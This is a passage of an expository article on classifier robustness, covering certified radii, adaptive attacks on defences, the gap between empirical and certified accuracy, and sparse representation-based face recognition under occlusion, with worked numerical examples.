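# Robustness of learned classifiers to occlusion, corruption and distribution shift: what is guaranteed and when the guarantee fails

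## What a robustness guarantee says

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bicycle" or "car" for a photograph, or a name for a face. Engineers usually obtain one by fitting a function to examples whose classes people already know. A classifier is robust if it still gives the right class when an input differs from those examples in a way that doesn't change its true class, as when a scarf covers half the face or dim light makes the picture grainy. Learned classifiers often aren't robust. From 2013 onwards, researchers showed that a change too faint to see can switch the output of an otherwise accurate neural network (a classifier that stacks many layers of simple arithmetic). Researchers then proposed many repairs, most of which failed. A smaller body of work proves guarantees of three kinds, each under its own assumptions: that certain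 changes cannot switch the output, that an algorithm can undo them, or that they can reduce accuracy by only a limited amount.

The classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the standard description, given by Li, Xie and Li (2020) in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, the classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If the scores are 0.7 for bicycle, 0.2 for motorbike and 0.1 for car, the margin is 0.5. The output cannot change while the winning class's margin over its best rival is positive, so proving robustness at an input means proving that this margin stays above zero under every change the guarantee covers.

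A classifier's error is the probability that it misclassifies a random draw from a population, meaning a probability distribution over inputs and their true classes. A test set estimates this error, but the estimate gives no information about how the classifier handles inputs very close to any particular test image.

### One photograph, altered four ways

When a camera photographs a parked bicycle in poor light, its sensor adds grain to the image. This is random corruption, meaning that the change happens by chance and without regard to the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) collects 15 types of such corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression), each at five severities, and proposes scoring a classifier by its average accuracy over them.

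Occlusion, such as a lamp post hiding the front wheel, can change the covered pixels to any value but leaves the surrounding pixels unchanged. *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008) models this as an error that may be arbitrarily large on the pixels it affects.

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes for a particular photograph and classifier to make the classifier give the wrong answer. The change is typically so faint that a person still sees the same object. Because it is chosen deliberately, not at random, the relevant measure is the classifier's worst-case performance.

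In the last case, the owner photographs the same bicycle at dusk in the snow, and all the other pictures the classifier now receives are taken in similar conditions. This is distribution shift, a difference between the population the training examples came from and the population the classifier is used on. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that lighting and weather vary with time and place, so no single limit on the size of the change fits every photograph.

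These kinds of change can overlap. Falling snow is a corruption that also hides parts of the object, and an attacker can cover part of the wheel with a printed sticker. The kinds differ in who or what chooses the change and in which pixels it may alter.

### The size of a change

Any guarantee needs a threat model, the set of alterations it covers, and most threat models limit the size of the change. There are several ways to measure size. Write the change as a list $\delta$ with one entry per pixel. Its ℓ0 size is the number of nonzero entries. The ℓ1 size adds up their absolute values, the ℓ2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute entry. For the 10,000-pixel bicycle:

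| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One white pixel turned black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel brightened by 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The faint brightening and the single black pixel have the same ℓ2 size. But a guarantee for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.03, near a common choice in experiments, covers the brightening and not the black pixel, while a guarantee for changes to any five pixels covers only the black pixel. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the norm is given with it.

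The black pixel is a sparse change, meaning that it has few nonzero entries. An input can also be represented sparsely, by combining a few columns, called atoms, of a matrix $A$ called a dictionary. In the simplest case, the atoms are the training photographs. Wright and Ma write a damaged photograph as $y = Ax + e$, where $x$ gives the amount of each atom and $e$ is the error on the damaged pixels.

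A three-pixel example shows why sparsity helps. The atoms are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the observed picture is (2, 2, 5). Twice the first atom plus an error of 5 on the last pixel explains the picture with two nonzero numbers. Five times the second atom also works, but it needs errors of 2 and −3 on the first two pixels, for a total of three nonzero numbers. No other explanation uses only two, so the sparsest explanation is the one with the first atom. Sparse representation-based classification (SRC) applies this idea by assigning the input to the class whose training images best reconstruct it after a sparse error is removed.

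### A certificate that fits on one line

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction on one input cannot change under any alteration in a stated set. The simplest case is a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The classifier predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The score serves as the difference between two class scores, so $|f(x)|$ is the margin.

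Adding a change $r$ moves the score by $w \cdot r$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that movement:

$$|w \cdot r| \le \|w\|_2 \, \|r\|_2 .$$

A change shorter than $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$ therefore cannot bring the score to zero. This certificate, the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, is the distance from $x$ to the boundary between the classes. It is exact because a change of that length reaches the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this change as $r = -f(x)\,w / \|w\|_2^2$.

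With two pixels, let $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -2.8$ and $x = (0.8, 0.6)$. The score is 2.4 + 2.4 − 2.8 = 2 and the weight vector has length 5, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 2/5 = 0.4. The shortest change that brings the score to zero is (−0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4 and moves the input to (0.56, 0.28). For ℓ∞ changes, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, and the radius is about 0.29. For ℓ1 changes, the divisor is the largest absolute weight, 4, and the radius is 0.5. No certificate holds when one pixel can take any value, because blacking out either pixel lowers the score to −0.4.

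The same reasoning applies beyond weighted sums. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its value never changes by more than $L$ times the size of the change in its input. For the weighted sum, $L$ is the length of $w$. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove the general version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For each rival class, the gap between the winning score and the rival's score is divided by the Lipschitz constant of that gap, and the smallest quotient is a safe radius. Overestimating $L$ gives a smaller but still valid radius, while underestimating it gives a radius that is not guaranteed to be safe. The paper's CLEVER score estimates the constant for large networks from a sample of slopes. Because the sample may miss the steepest point, the score estimates a safe radius but does not guarantee one.

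A classifier's certified radius and its error are separate properties. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with images that contain one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical images are also brighter by a tiny amount $a$ at every pixel, and the horizontal ones are darker by $a$. A linear classifier that sums the pixel values makes no errors, but it relies on this brightness difference and ignores the line's direction. With 5 by 5 images and $a$ = 0.01, each image is an ℓ2 distance of only 0.05 from the decision boundary, and darkening every pixel of a vertical image by 0.01 moves it there. Fawzi et al. also note that a constant classifier has the opposite properties: nothing can change its output, but it is useless.

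The same paper explains why a classifier can tolerate random noise but still be fooled by a small adversarial change. In a space of $d$ pixels, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so most of a random change doesn't affect the classifier's score. For linear classifiers, the tolerable amount of random noise exceeds the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, and $\sqrt{d}$ is 100 for the bicycle. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds that the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$ for an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. An attacker with just one per cent of the dimensions therefore reduces the factor from 100 to 10.

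### Every alteration, nearly every alteration, the average

A certificate covers one input and every alteration of it that the threat model allows. Some certificates, such as those from randomized smoothing, hold only with a stated confidence, say 99.9 per cent. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and bases the certificate on the share of votes each class receives. The uncertainty comes from the random sampling of these copies, and the certificate still covers every alteration in the threat model.

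A recovery theorem guarantees that, under stated conditions, an algorithm finds the true clean signal and the true error from their sum. Wright and Ma's theorem covers "almost all sign-and-support patterns" of the error. The support is the set of damaged pixels, and the signs indicate whether each one became brighter or darker. The theorem holds as image size tends to infinity, for a particular random model of the dictionary.

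A population bound limits how much a classifier's average performance can change when the population shifts. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if a classifier's inputs are suitably randomised, its accuracy on the original population and on any population within a given Wasserstein distance differs by no more than a stated function of that distance. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the smallest average change that turns one population into the other, so some inputs may change a lot provided that others change little.

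A toy classifier shows how much worst-case and random errors can differ. An image has five pixels, all of brightness $b$, and its class is "light" if $b$ exceeds 0.5. The classifier compares the median pixel brightness with 0.5. Let $b$ = 0.8. Altering two pixels leaves three at 0.8, so the median stays at 0.8 whatever the new values are. The prediction is therefore certified against any change to two pixels (ℓ0 size 2). It is not certified against changes to three, because blacking out three pixels makes the median black. But if each of the three becomes brighter or darker at random, the median moves in only two of the eight sign patterns, "all brighter" and "all darker". In the other six it stays at exactly 0.8, however large the errors.

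In a larger image with 10,001 pixels, if 6,001 are altered and the signs are random, about 3,000 errors go each way. The median fails only if more than 5,000 go the same way, which is over fifty standard deviations from the expected count. Recovery therefore succeeds for all but a vanishing share of sign patterns, but an adversary who darkens 5,001 pixels makes it fail every time. So recovery for nearly all patterns does not certify robustness to that many altered pixels. It also doesn't bound the error on a population of images, because "nearly all" counts every pattern equally, while real damage may produce some patterns more often than others. If the damage is always a shadow, for example, every error has the same sign, and the method can fail on every photograph.

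Certificates do not provide the other two guarantees either. A classifier that always outputs "light" has a certificate at every input against every alteration, but it does not recover any brightness, and it is wrong half the time on a population that is half dark.

A bound on average accuracy does not identify which images will fail. For example, a classifier might correctly label 100 images as light, 99 with brightness 0.8 and one with 0.501, before the scenes dim unevenly by an average of 0.03. The total dimming is 3, and flipping a 0.8 image takes 0.3, so at most ten images can flip and accuracy cannot fall below 90 per cent. This bound holds for every such shift, but the borderline image flips when it dims by 0.001, so any certificate for it must cover less dimming than that. A certificate for one 0.8 image does not cover the other 99 images.

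With extra assumptions, certificates for individual inputs can also limit the effect of a distribution shift. If every input in the population has a certificate of radius $r$, and the shift doesn't change the true classes, then a shift of average size $\varepsilon$ can flip the predictions on at most a fraction $\varepsilon / r$ of the inputs. Requiring certificates for the whole population is a strong assumption.

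*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) offers an intermediate guarantee, which counts an input as failed only if more than a chosen fraction of the perturbations around it cause an error. If that fraction is one per cent, a classifier may pass at an input where an attacker still succeeds, because the attacker needs only one perturbation that causes an error. The guarantee is therefore a sensible target for random noise such as grain, but a poor one when an attacker chooses the perturbation.

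### Why surviving attacks is not a proof

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, and a certificate gives a lower bound. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who only darkens the first pixel needs a change of 0.67. A tester who tried only that attack, at sizes up to 0.6, would report no failures, although a change of 0.4 is enough to cause one. A prover who knows only that the length of $w$ is at most 8 would certify that no change smaller than 0.25 causes a failure. The true distance lies between 0.25 and 0.67.

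The same gap separates empirical from certified robustness over a test set. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right, a prover certifies 60 of those 90 at some size of change, and an attack of the same size flips 20 of them. Certified accuracy, the share both right and certified, is 60 per cent, and accuracy under attack is 70 per cent. Accuracy against the best possible attack is therefore between 60 and 70 per cent. Ten photographs remain undecided, because either an undiscovered attack would flip them or the proof technique is too loose to certify them. The range can only narrow as better attacks lower the upper figure and better proofs raise the lower one. The gap is substantial for real networks, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) still reports one between the best empirical and the best certified defences across various set-ups.

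The choice of attack affects how misleading the upper figure can be. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's loss fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any failures. For example, rounding pixel values before classifying makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it makes no progress.

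An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner built several in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Against rounding and similar steps, they run the defence as usual to compute the output, but compute the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. This works because such steps barely alter the picture. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models set out in the defences' own papers.

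If random guessing finds failures that a gradient attack misses, or if the attack succeeds less than 100 per cent of the time with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack is broken and its failure is not evidence of robustness.

A defence can still fail after its designers have tested it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

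A more recent case is the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere". Its designers argued for it partly on the grounds that its gradients look meaningful to people. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that they do, but that the defence has very little robustness. The same paper warns that adaptive evaluations can also contain bugs, and a bug in an attack usually makes the defence look stronger than it is.

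Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas defending it requires proving that no attack can work. A certificate proves this only for attacks within its threat model. The two-pixel classifier has a sound certificate for every change of ℓ2 length below 0.4, but turning one pixel black falls outside that bound and still makes it misclassify.

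## Recognising an occluded image by sparse reconstruction

One black pixel makes the two-pixel linear classifier fail because the error directly changes the score. Sparse representation-based classification (SRC) subtracts an estimate of the error before classifying the image. *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (Wright, Yang and colleagues, 2009) introduced SRC for recognising faces, including faces partly hidden by a disguise.

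SRC needs several frontal photographs of each person, aligned so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall on the same pixels in every picture. Each photograph becomes a column of numbers, scaled to Euclidean length 1. The columns for person $i$ form a matrix $A_i$, and the matrices for all $k$ people, side by side, form the dictionary $A = [A_1 \mid \cdots \mid A_k]$. For a new photograph $y$, SRC solves

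$$\min_{x,\,e} \; \|x\|_1 + \|e\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y = Ax + e .$$

As before, $x$ weights the training photographs and $e$ is the error. Many pairs satisfy the equation (setting $x$ to zero and $e$ to $y$ always works), and the minimisation picks the pair with the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimising the number of nonzero entries would target sparsity more directly, but Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, note that finding the best small subset of columns is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently. Minimising the sum of absolute values also tends to produce sparse answers, and a linear programme can do it.

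In the last step, SRC keeps only the coefficients $x_i$ for each person $i$ and computes the residual $\|y - A_i x_i - e\|_2$, the size of the part of the cleaned photograph that person $i$'s pictures don't explain. It then chooses the person with the smallest residual. This is more reliable than the simpler method of choosing the person with the largest single coefficient, because noise can scatter small coefficients over several people, and the residual takes all of one person's photographs into account. When slight noise affects every pixel, the equation can be relaxed to hold within a small tolerance.

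### Why old photographs can reproduce a new one

The method assumes that a new picture of someone is close to a weighted sum of their earlier pictures. There is a physical reason to expect this for changes in lighting. Light adds up, so the image of a face under two lamps is the sum of its images under each lamp alone.

Suppose the skin is matte and reflects light equally in all directions (a Lambertian surface). The brightness of a lit pixel is then the share of light that the skin reflects there, times the dot product of the direction the skin faces and the direction the light comes from. Three numbers describe the light's direction and strength, so without shadows every image is a weighted sum of three basic images. This fails where the skin faces away from the lamp, because the brightness there is zero, not negative. But each patch of matte skin collects light from a whole hemisphere,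 which blurs out the fine detail of the lighting. To a good approximation, only nine broad patterns of light matter: a uniform one, three that vary linearly with direction and five that vary quadratically. The images therefore lie near a nine-dimensional subspace, even if they have many thousands of pixels.

Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011), in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*, checked this on Extended Yale B, a set of photographs of 38 people under controlled lighting. They computed the singular values of each person's images, which measure how much the images vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Most of the variation lay in the first few directions, and after they removed sparse errors such as highlights and cast shadows, only the first nine singular values were significant. The AR database, whose photographs also vary in expression, gave six to nine dimensions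 per person after the same treatment. They caution that the AR result may not come from the physics of matte surfaces, because the photographers repeated the same conditions on different days.

Highlights, cast shadows and coverings violate the nine-dimensional model, but $e$ can represent them because each affects only part of the image. A turned head or a shifted picture changes nearly every pixel, which is too many for a sparse $e$ to represent.

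### Five pixels

Suppose two people have one training picture each, A = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and B = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). The new picture is (1, 1, 1, 1, 9), which is A with the last pixel badly wrong.

Ordinary least squares, applied to one person at a time, wrongly picks B. The best multiple of A is 2.6, and the squared errors add up to 51.2. The best multiple of B is 1, with errors (0, −1, −2, −3, 4), whose squares add up to 30. Squaring causes the mistake. An error of 8 on one pixel adds 64 to the total, so a perfect fit on four pixels with a large miss on the fifth scores worse than smaller errors spread over several pixels. Fitting both pictures at once still favours B. The best combination is −2.2 times A plus 1.6 times B, and the squared residual is 49.8 if only B's part is kept and 166.4 if only A's is.

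SRC first scales the columns to length 1, so using A once costs $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and using B once costs $\sqrt{55} \approx 7.42$.

| Explanation of (1, 1, 1, 1, 9) | Cost of $x$ | Cost of $e$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with error (0, 0, 0, 0, 8) | 2.24 | 8 | 10.24 |
| A quarter of B (the best use of B alone) | 1.85 | 9.25 | 11.10 |
| No face, all error | 0 | 13 | 13 |

No mixture of A and B gives a smaller $\|x\|_1 + \|e\|_1$ than the first row. To prove this, let $\nu = (1, \sqrt5 - 2, 0, 0, 1)$. No entry of $\nu$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, its product with the scaled A is exactly 1, and its product with the scaled B is 0.87. So $\nu \cdot y = \nu \cdot Ax + \nu \cdot e$ cannot exceed $\|x\|_1 + \|e\|_1$ for any $x$ and $e$ that explain $y$. The first row's total equals $\nu \cdot y = 8 + \sqrt5 \approx 10.24$, so it is the minimum. SRC therefore returns A and the error (0,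 0, 0, 0, 8). A's residual is zero and B's is 2.24. The argument still works if the last pixel is 900 instead of 9, because $\nu \cdot y$ and the first row's total grow by the same amount.

If the columns are not scaled, A with an error of 8 and 0.4 times B with errors (0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, 7) both give a total of 9, and the minimisation no longer determines who is in the picture.

SRC can be wrong. If three pixels of A change to match B, giving (1, 1, 3, 4, 5), SRC chooses B with a single error, because its objective value is 8.42, against 11.24 for A. It's hard to call this a defect of the algorithm, since four of the five pixels now agree with B.

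### Random damage, blocks, sunglasses and scarves

Wright and colleagues ran their 2011 tests on Extended Yale B, training on the two subsets of photographs with the mildest lighting and testing on the third. They either corrupted randomly chosen pixels or covered a randomly placed block. For comparison, they ran two versions of least squares. "Joint" least squares fits all the training images at once by minimising $\|y - Ax\|_2$, then picks the person with the smallest residual. "Box" least squares adds columns to the dictionary that are pictures of grey boxes in various places, to represent whatever covers the face. The entries are percentages of test images recognised.

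| Pixels altered | Random: SRC | Random: joint | Random: box | Block: SRC | Block: joint | Block: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 20% | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| 30% | 100 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 87.4 | 92.7 |
| 40% | 100 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 90.3 | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| 50% | 100 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 66.2 |
| 60% | 99.3 | 59.4 | 59.9 | – | – | – |
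| 70% | 90.7 | 38.9 | 40.2 | – | – | – |
| 80% | 37.5 | 15.9 | 15.2 | – | – | – |
| 90% | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.3 | – | – | – |

SRC classifies every image correctly with half the pixels corrupted, but its accuracy falls sharply between 70 and 80 per cent corruption. The accuracy of least squares declines earlier and more gradually. This pattern is expected if ℓ1 minimisation recovers the true error exactly up to some threshold and fails beyond it, as recovery theorems suggest. Wright and colleagues note that the theorem of Wright and Ma does not prove this for real faces, because it assumes a random model of the dictionary.

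The breakdown point is the share of altered pixels beyond which the method stops recovering the right answer. It is estimated at about 30 per cent for contiguous blocks and about 60 per cent for scattered pixels, because a block is closer to the worst case than a random scatter is. When a block covers 50 per cent of the image, box least squares does slightly better than the method.

Synthetic blocks are still a kind test. The AR database includes pictures of people in real sunglasses and real scarves. For 100 of these people, at a resolution of 80 by 60 pixels, the 2011 results were these:

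| Covering | SRC | Joint least squares | Box least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 87% | 59.5% | 83% |
| Scarf | 59.5% | 85% | 82.5% |

A scarf covers over 40 per cent of the face, which is past the breakdown point for block occlusion. That explains why SRC does badly with scarves, but not why joint least squares, which does not account for occlusion, does so well.

The advantage is not stable. Wright and colleagues repeated the comparison at the full 165 by 120 pixels, with five training pictures per person instead of eight and three lighting conditions for each covering. With scarves, SRC recognised 65 to 68 per cent of faces and joint least squares 62 to 66 per cent. With sunglasses, SRC recognised 75 to 90 per cent and joint least squares 63 to 69 per cent. Each SRC answer took 259 seconds on average, on a computer of the time and with code not tuned for speed.

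SRC averaged 80 per cent across all eight kinds of test picture, and box least squares averaged 77.75. SRC's lead comes entirely from the two kinds with uncovered faces, smiling or screaming (it recognised 88 per cent of the screaming faces, against 59 for box least squares). On the six kinds with sunglasses or scarves, SRC averaged 75.3 per cent and box least squares 78. The tests show that SRC is better than least squares with a sensible set of boxes for scattered damage and for blocks up to about 40 per cent, but they don't show this for real coverings.

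Box least squares makes some use of the fact that a scarf covers a connected region, because each box is also connected, but SRC makes no use of it. Zhou, Wagner and colleagues (2009), in *Face Recognition With Contiguous Occlusion Using Markov Random Fields*, point out that SRC ignores the order of the pixels, so shuffling every image in the same way would leave its answers unchanged. One early fix was to cut the face into blocks and compute a separate sparse representation for each, which raised the AR scores to 97.5 per cent for sunglasses and 93.5 per cent for scarves. However, the choice of blocks is rather arbitrary and suits some coverings better than others.

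Zhou and colleagues estimate the covered region directly. For each person in turn, their algorithm starts by assuming that nothing is covered and fits the new picture with that person's training images, minimising the sum of absolute errors. It then labels pixels with large errors as covered, but penalises different labels on neighbouring pixels, so the covered region tends to form large patches. It refits using only the uncovered pixels, relabels, and usually settles after five or six rounds. In the same AR setting, the method recognised 99 to 100 per cent of faces in sunglasses and 97 to 97.5 per cent in scarves. SRC solves a convex problem, so a solver finds the true minimum, but fitting and labelling together is not convex, and the alternation may stop at a labelling that is only locally best.

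### Does the sparsity matter?

Shi, Eriksson and colleagues argued in *Is face recognition really a compressive sensing problem?* (2011) that the linear model is false for the usual face data, and that least squares is more accurate and far faster.

One test of the model stacked all 26 AR pictures of each of 100 people into one matrix. If 13 pictures of a person were enough to reproduce the other 13, the matrix would have rank at most 1,300, and its singular values would drop sharply after the 1,300th. They did not drop sharply there, or anywhere else after the first few.

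This is good evidence against an exact linear model, but SRC needs only an approximate one. If each person's pictures lie only near a subspace, the small deviations of 100 people add up, and any drop in the singular values can disappear. Wright and colleagues similarly reply that the singular values for all the people together are little evidence about any one face. They add that the matrix included the disguised pictures, which make up 12 of each person's 26. Nobody had claimed that the subspace for a person's face also contains disguises such as scarves.

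Shi and colleagues used 1,400 pictures of uncovered faces for training and 600 test pictures for each disguise. Box least squares recognised 78.5 per cent of people in sunglasses and 79.5 per cent in scarves, compared with 40.17 and 55.17 per cent for the ℓ1 method.

But least squares used all 19,800 pixels, while the ℓ1 method used 300 random projections, each a random weighted sum of all the pixels. Wright and colleagues observe that a minimiser of that reduced problem has at most 300 nonzero entries. A scarf alters about 8,000 pixels, so the error term could not describe it. The 2009 paper had also used random projections, but only for undamaged faces. Wright and colleagues also object that a separate experiment, on recognising undisguised faces, drew its training pictures at random from all 26, so the dictionary could include people in scarves and sunglasses.

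I think the reply succeeds against the headline numbers, and the full-resolution results above are the fairer comparison.

Another part of the objection still holds. Shi and colleagues argue that a small $\|x\|_1$ does not protect against outliers, and that robustness requires putting the ℓ1 norm on the error, by minimising $\|y - Ax\|_1$. Wright and colleagues largely agree, since they attribute all of SRC's robustness to the sparse error term. In the five-pixel example, minimising the sum of absolute errors with no penalty on $x$ also returns A and the error of 8.

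The two sides also agree, in effect, that squared error suits random noise in every pixel better than the ℓ1 norm does, so the choice of norm for the error depends on the kind of corruption expected. When Shi and colleagues added such noise, least squares performed reasonably well and the ℓ1 method did poorly. Wright and colleagues state that squared error is optimal for dense Gaussian noise.

Shi and colleagues point out that the error term, with one free entry per pixel, can reproduce any picture without using a face at all. SRC discourages this by minimising the combined $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients and the error. An evenly lit face of brightness $b$ on $m$ pixels adds $bm$ to that norm when represented as pure error, but only $b\sqrt{m}$ when represented as a multiple of a training picture scaled to unit length. The pure-error value is about 140 times larger at 19,800 pixels but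 only 2.2 times larger at five, which helps explain why SRC benefits from large images.

According to the collaborative-representation argument, also from 2011, sparse coefficients mostly don't help to tell people apart, and the benefit comes from fitting the new picture with everybody's photographs at once. A few pictures of one person rarely span all the ways that person can look, but other people's photographs can fill in what is missing because faces resemble one another. *Fast L1-Minimization Algorithms For Robust Face Recognition* (2010) describes the pictures of all subjects as crowded into an extremely small part of the space of images.

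The geometry shows why this need not blur the identities. Let $\hat y$ be the joint least-squares reconstruction, $\chi_i$ the part of it contributed by person $i$, and $\bar\chi_i$ the part contributed by everyone else. These three vectors form a triangle, so by the law of sines the squared residual for person $i$ is

$$\|y - \hat y\|_2^2 + \|\hat y\|_2^2 \, \frac{\sin^2(\hat y, \chi_i)}{\sin^2(\chi_i, \bar\chi_i)} ,$$

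where each sine is that of the angle between the two vectors. The first term is the same for everybody. The second is small when person $i$'s contribution points the same way as the whole reconstruction and the other people's contribution points somewhere else, so the residual checks both at once.

Joint least squares becomes unstable with many people, so some penalty on $x$ is necessary. One proposal is to penalise its squared ℓ2 norm, which gives the coefficients in closed form as $(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix multiplying $y$ does not depend on the new picture, so it needs computing only once. In 2011 tests on uncovered faces reduced to 300 features, this method recognised 93.7 per cent on AR against 93.3 for SRC, and both scored 97.9 per cent on Extended Yale B. It ran up to about 1,600 times faster than SRC. With sunglasses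 it fell to 68.5 per cent against SRC's 87, and with scarves it reached 90.5 against 59.5, much the same split as for joint least squares. So for clean faces the ℓ1 penalty on $x$ seems to improve accuracy very little, while the ℓ1 penalty on $e$ is worth the extra computation when the damage is sparse enough.

### Shifted pictures, turned heads and too few photographs

All of these methods assume that the pictures are aligned. A striped five-pixel picture, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) when it moves one pixel to the right. The dot product of the two is zero, so the multiple of the original that best approximates the shifted copy is zero. The effect is milder for faces because they are smoother than stripes, but a small shift still leaves errors along every edge, and these errors are not sparse.

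Wagner, Wright and colleagues (2012), in *Toward a practical face recognition system*, report that many face-recognition algorithms do well on public data sets but degrade sharply in real use, mostly because lighting, misalignment and occlusion occur together. Their own method assumes carefully taken training pictures and only loosely controlled test pictures, and uses sparse representation both to align and to recognise faces.

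The general idea is to treat the position of the face as a further unknown. Let $\tau$ stand for a shift, rotation and change of scale, and $y \circ \tau$ for the picture after that movement. For a small further movement $\Delta\tau$, the picture changes by roughly $J\Delta\tau$, where the columns of $J$ record how each pixel responds to each kind of movement. The algorithm can then look for the $x$, $e$ and $\Delta\tau$ that satisfy

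$$y \circ \tau + J\,\Delta\tau = A_i x + e$$

with the smallest $\|e\|_1$, move the picture accordingly, and repeat. Every round is a convex problem, but the linear approximation holds only for small movements, so the first guess at the position has to be fairly good. Jia and colleagues (2012), in *Robust and Practical Face Recognition via Structured Sparsity*, also align automatically, with a norm that favours errors in contiguous regions over scattered ones, and report better results than SRC on benchmark faces.

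SRC can also fail because the dictionary has too few photographs of a person, and no alignment can fix this. Suppose faces have two pixels, and the dictionary holds one picture of Paul lit from the left, (3, 1), and one picture of Quentin, (1, 2). A new picture of Paul lit from the right is (1, 3). SRC scales the dictionary pictures to unit length and minimises the combined ℓ1 norm of the coefficients and the error. The minimum is 3.24, given by Quentin's picture plus an error of 1 on the second pixel, so SRC identifies the new picture as Quentin. If the dictionary also held a picture of Paul lit from the right, that picture alone would explain the new one with a norm of 3.16, and SRC would identify it as Paul.

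Wagner and colleagues deal with this by using projectors when they collect the training pictures, lighting each person in enough different ways that the images span what uncontrolled lighting is likely to produce. This is practical for controlling access to a building, but no use where only one photograph of each person exists. Wright and colleagues concede that the assumption behind SRC clearly fails in that case.

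Weaver and Saito (2016), in *Improving Sparse Representation-Based Classification Using Local Principal Component Analysis*, explain why SRC often identifies the right person even when that person's training pictures cannot fully reproduce the test image. Other people's pictures may supply what is missing, and the right person can still have the smallest residual. Using other people's pictures in this way leads to mistakes when two people look alike. Adding copies of the existing photographs doesn't help, because the copies don't enlarge the span of the training set.

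Changes of pose and expression are harder to handle because the images of a turning head lie on a curve, not in a flat subspace. Weaver and Saito approximate the curve near each training picture by its tangent there. They estimate the tangent directions from neighbouring pictures of the same person, add them to the dictionary as extra columns, and drop training pictures that are far from the new one. On one synthetic data set and three face databases, this could beat SRC when training pictures were few or the classes were curved. The method still needs neighbouring pictures to estimate the directions. The system of Wagner and colleagues trains only on frontal pictures, and Wright and colleagues claim only that it handles moderate changes of pose.

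## What is proved about correcting corrupted and occluded pixels

SRC recognised every Extended Yale B test image even with half the pixels corrupted at random. A recovery theorem would explain this if it showed that the true weights $x$ and the true error $e$ are the only minimiser of $\|x\|_1 + \|e\|_1$. The classical theorem is far too weak to show this for so much corruption. A later theorem covers this much corruption, but only for an idealised set of photographs.

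### Why coherence explains so little

The error term amounts to extra columns in the dictionary. Let $D = [A \mid I]$, where each column of the identity matrix $I$ is a picture with a single 1 at one pixel. The pair $(x, e)$ then becomes one list $z$ with $y = Dz$. The coherence $\mu$ of $D$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length columns. The classical condition is that if some $z$ explains $y$ with fewer than

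$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right)$$

nonzero entries, then ℓ1 minimisation finds that $z$.

The proof compares $z$ with any other explanation, which has the form $z + h$ with $Dh = 0$. Taking the inner product of $Dh$ with column $j$ gives $|h_j| \le \mu(\|h\|_1 - |h_j|)$, so no entry of $h$ accounts for more than a fraction $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of $\|h\|_1$. If $z$ has $k$ nonzero entries, the entries of $h$ in those positions account for at most a fraction $k\mu/(1+\mu)$ of $\|h\|_1$. When $k$ is below the bound, this fraction is less than half, so changing $z$ to $z + h$ adds more to the sum of absolute values outside those positions than it can remove inside them.

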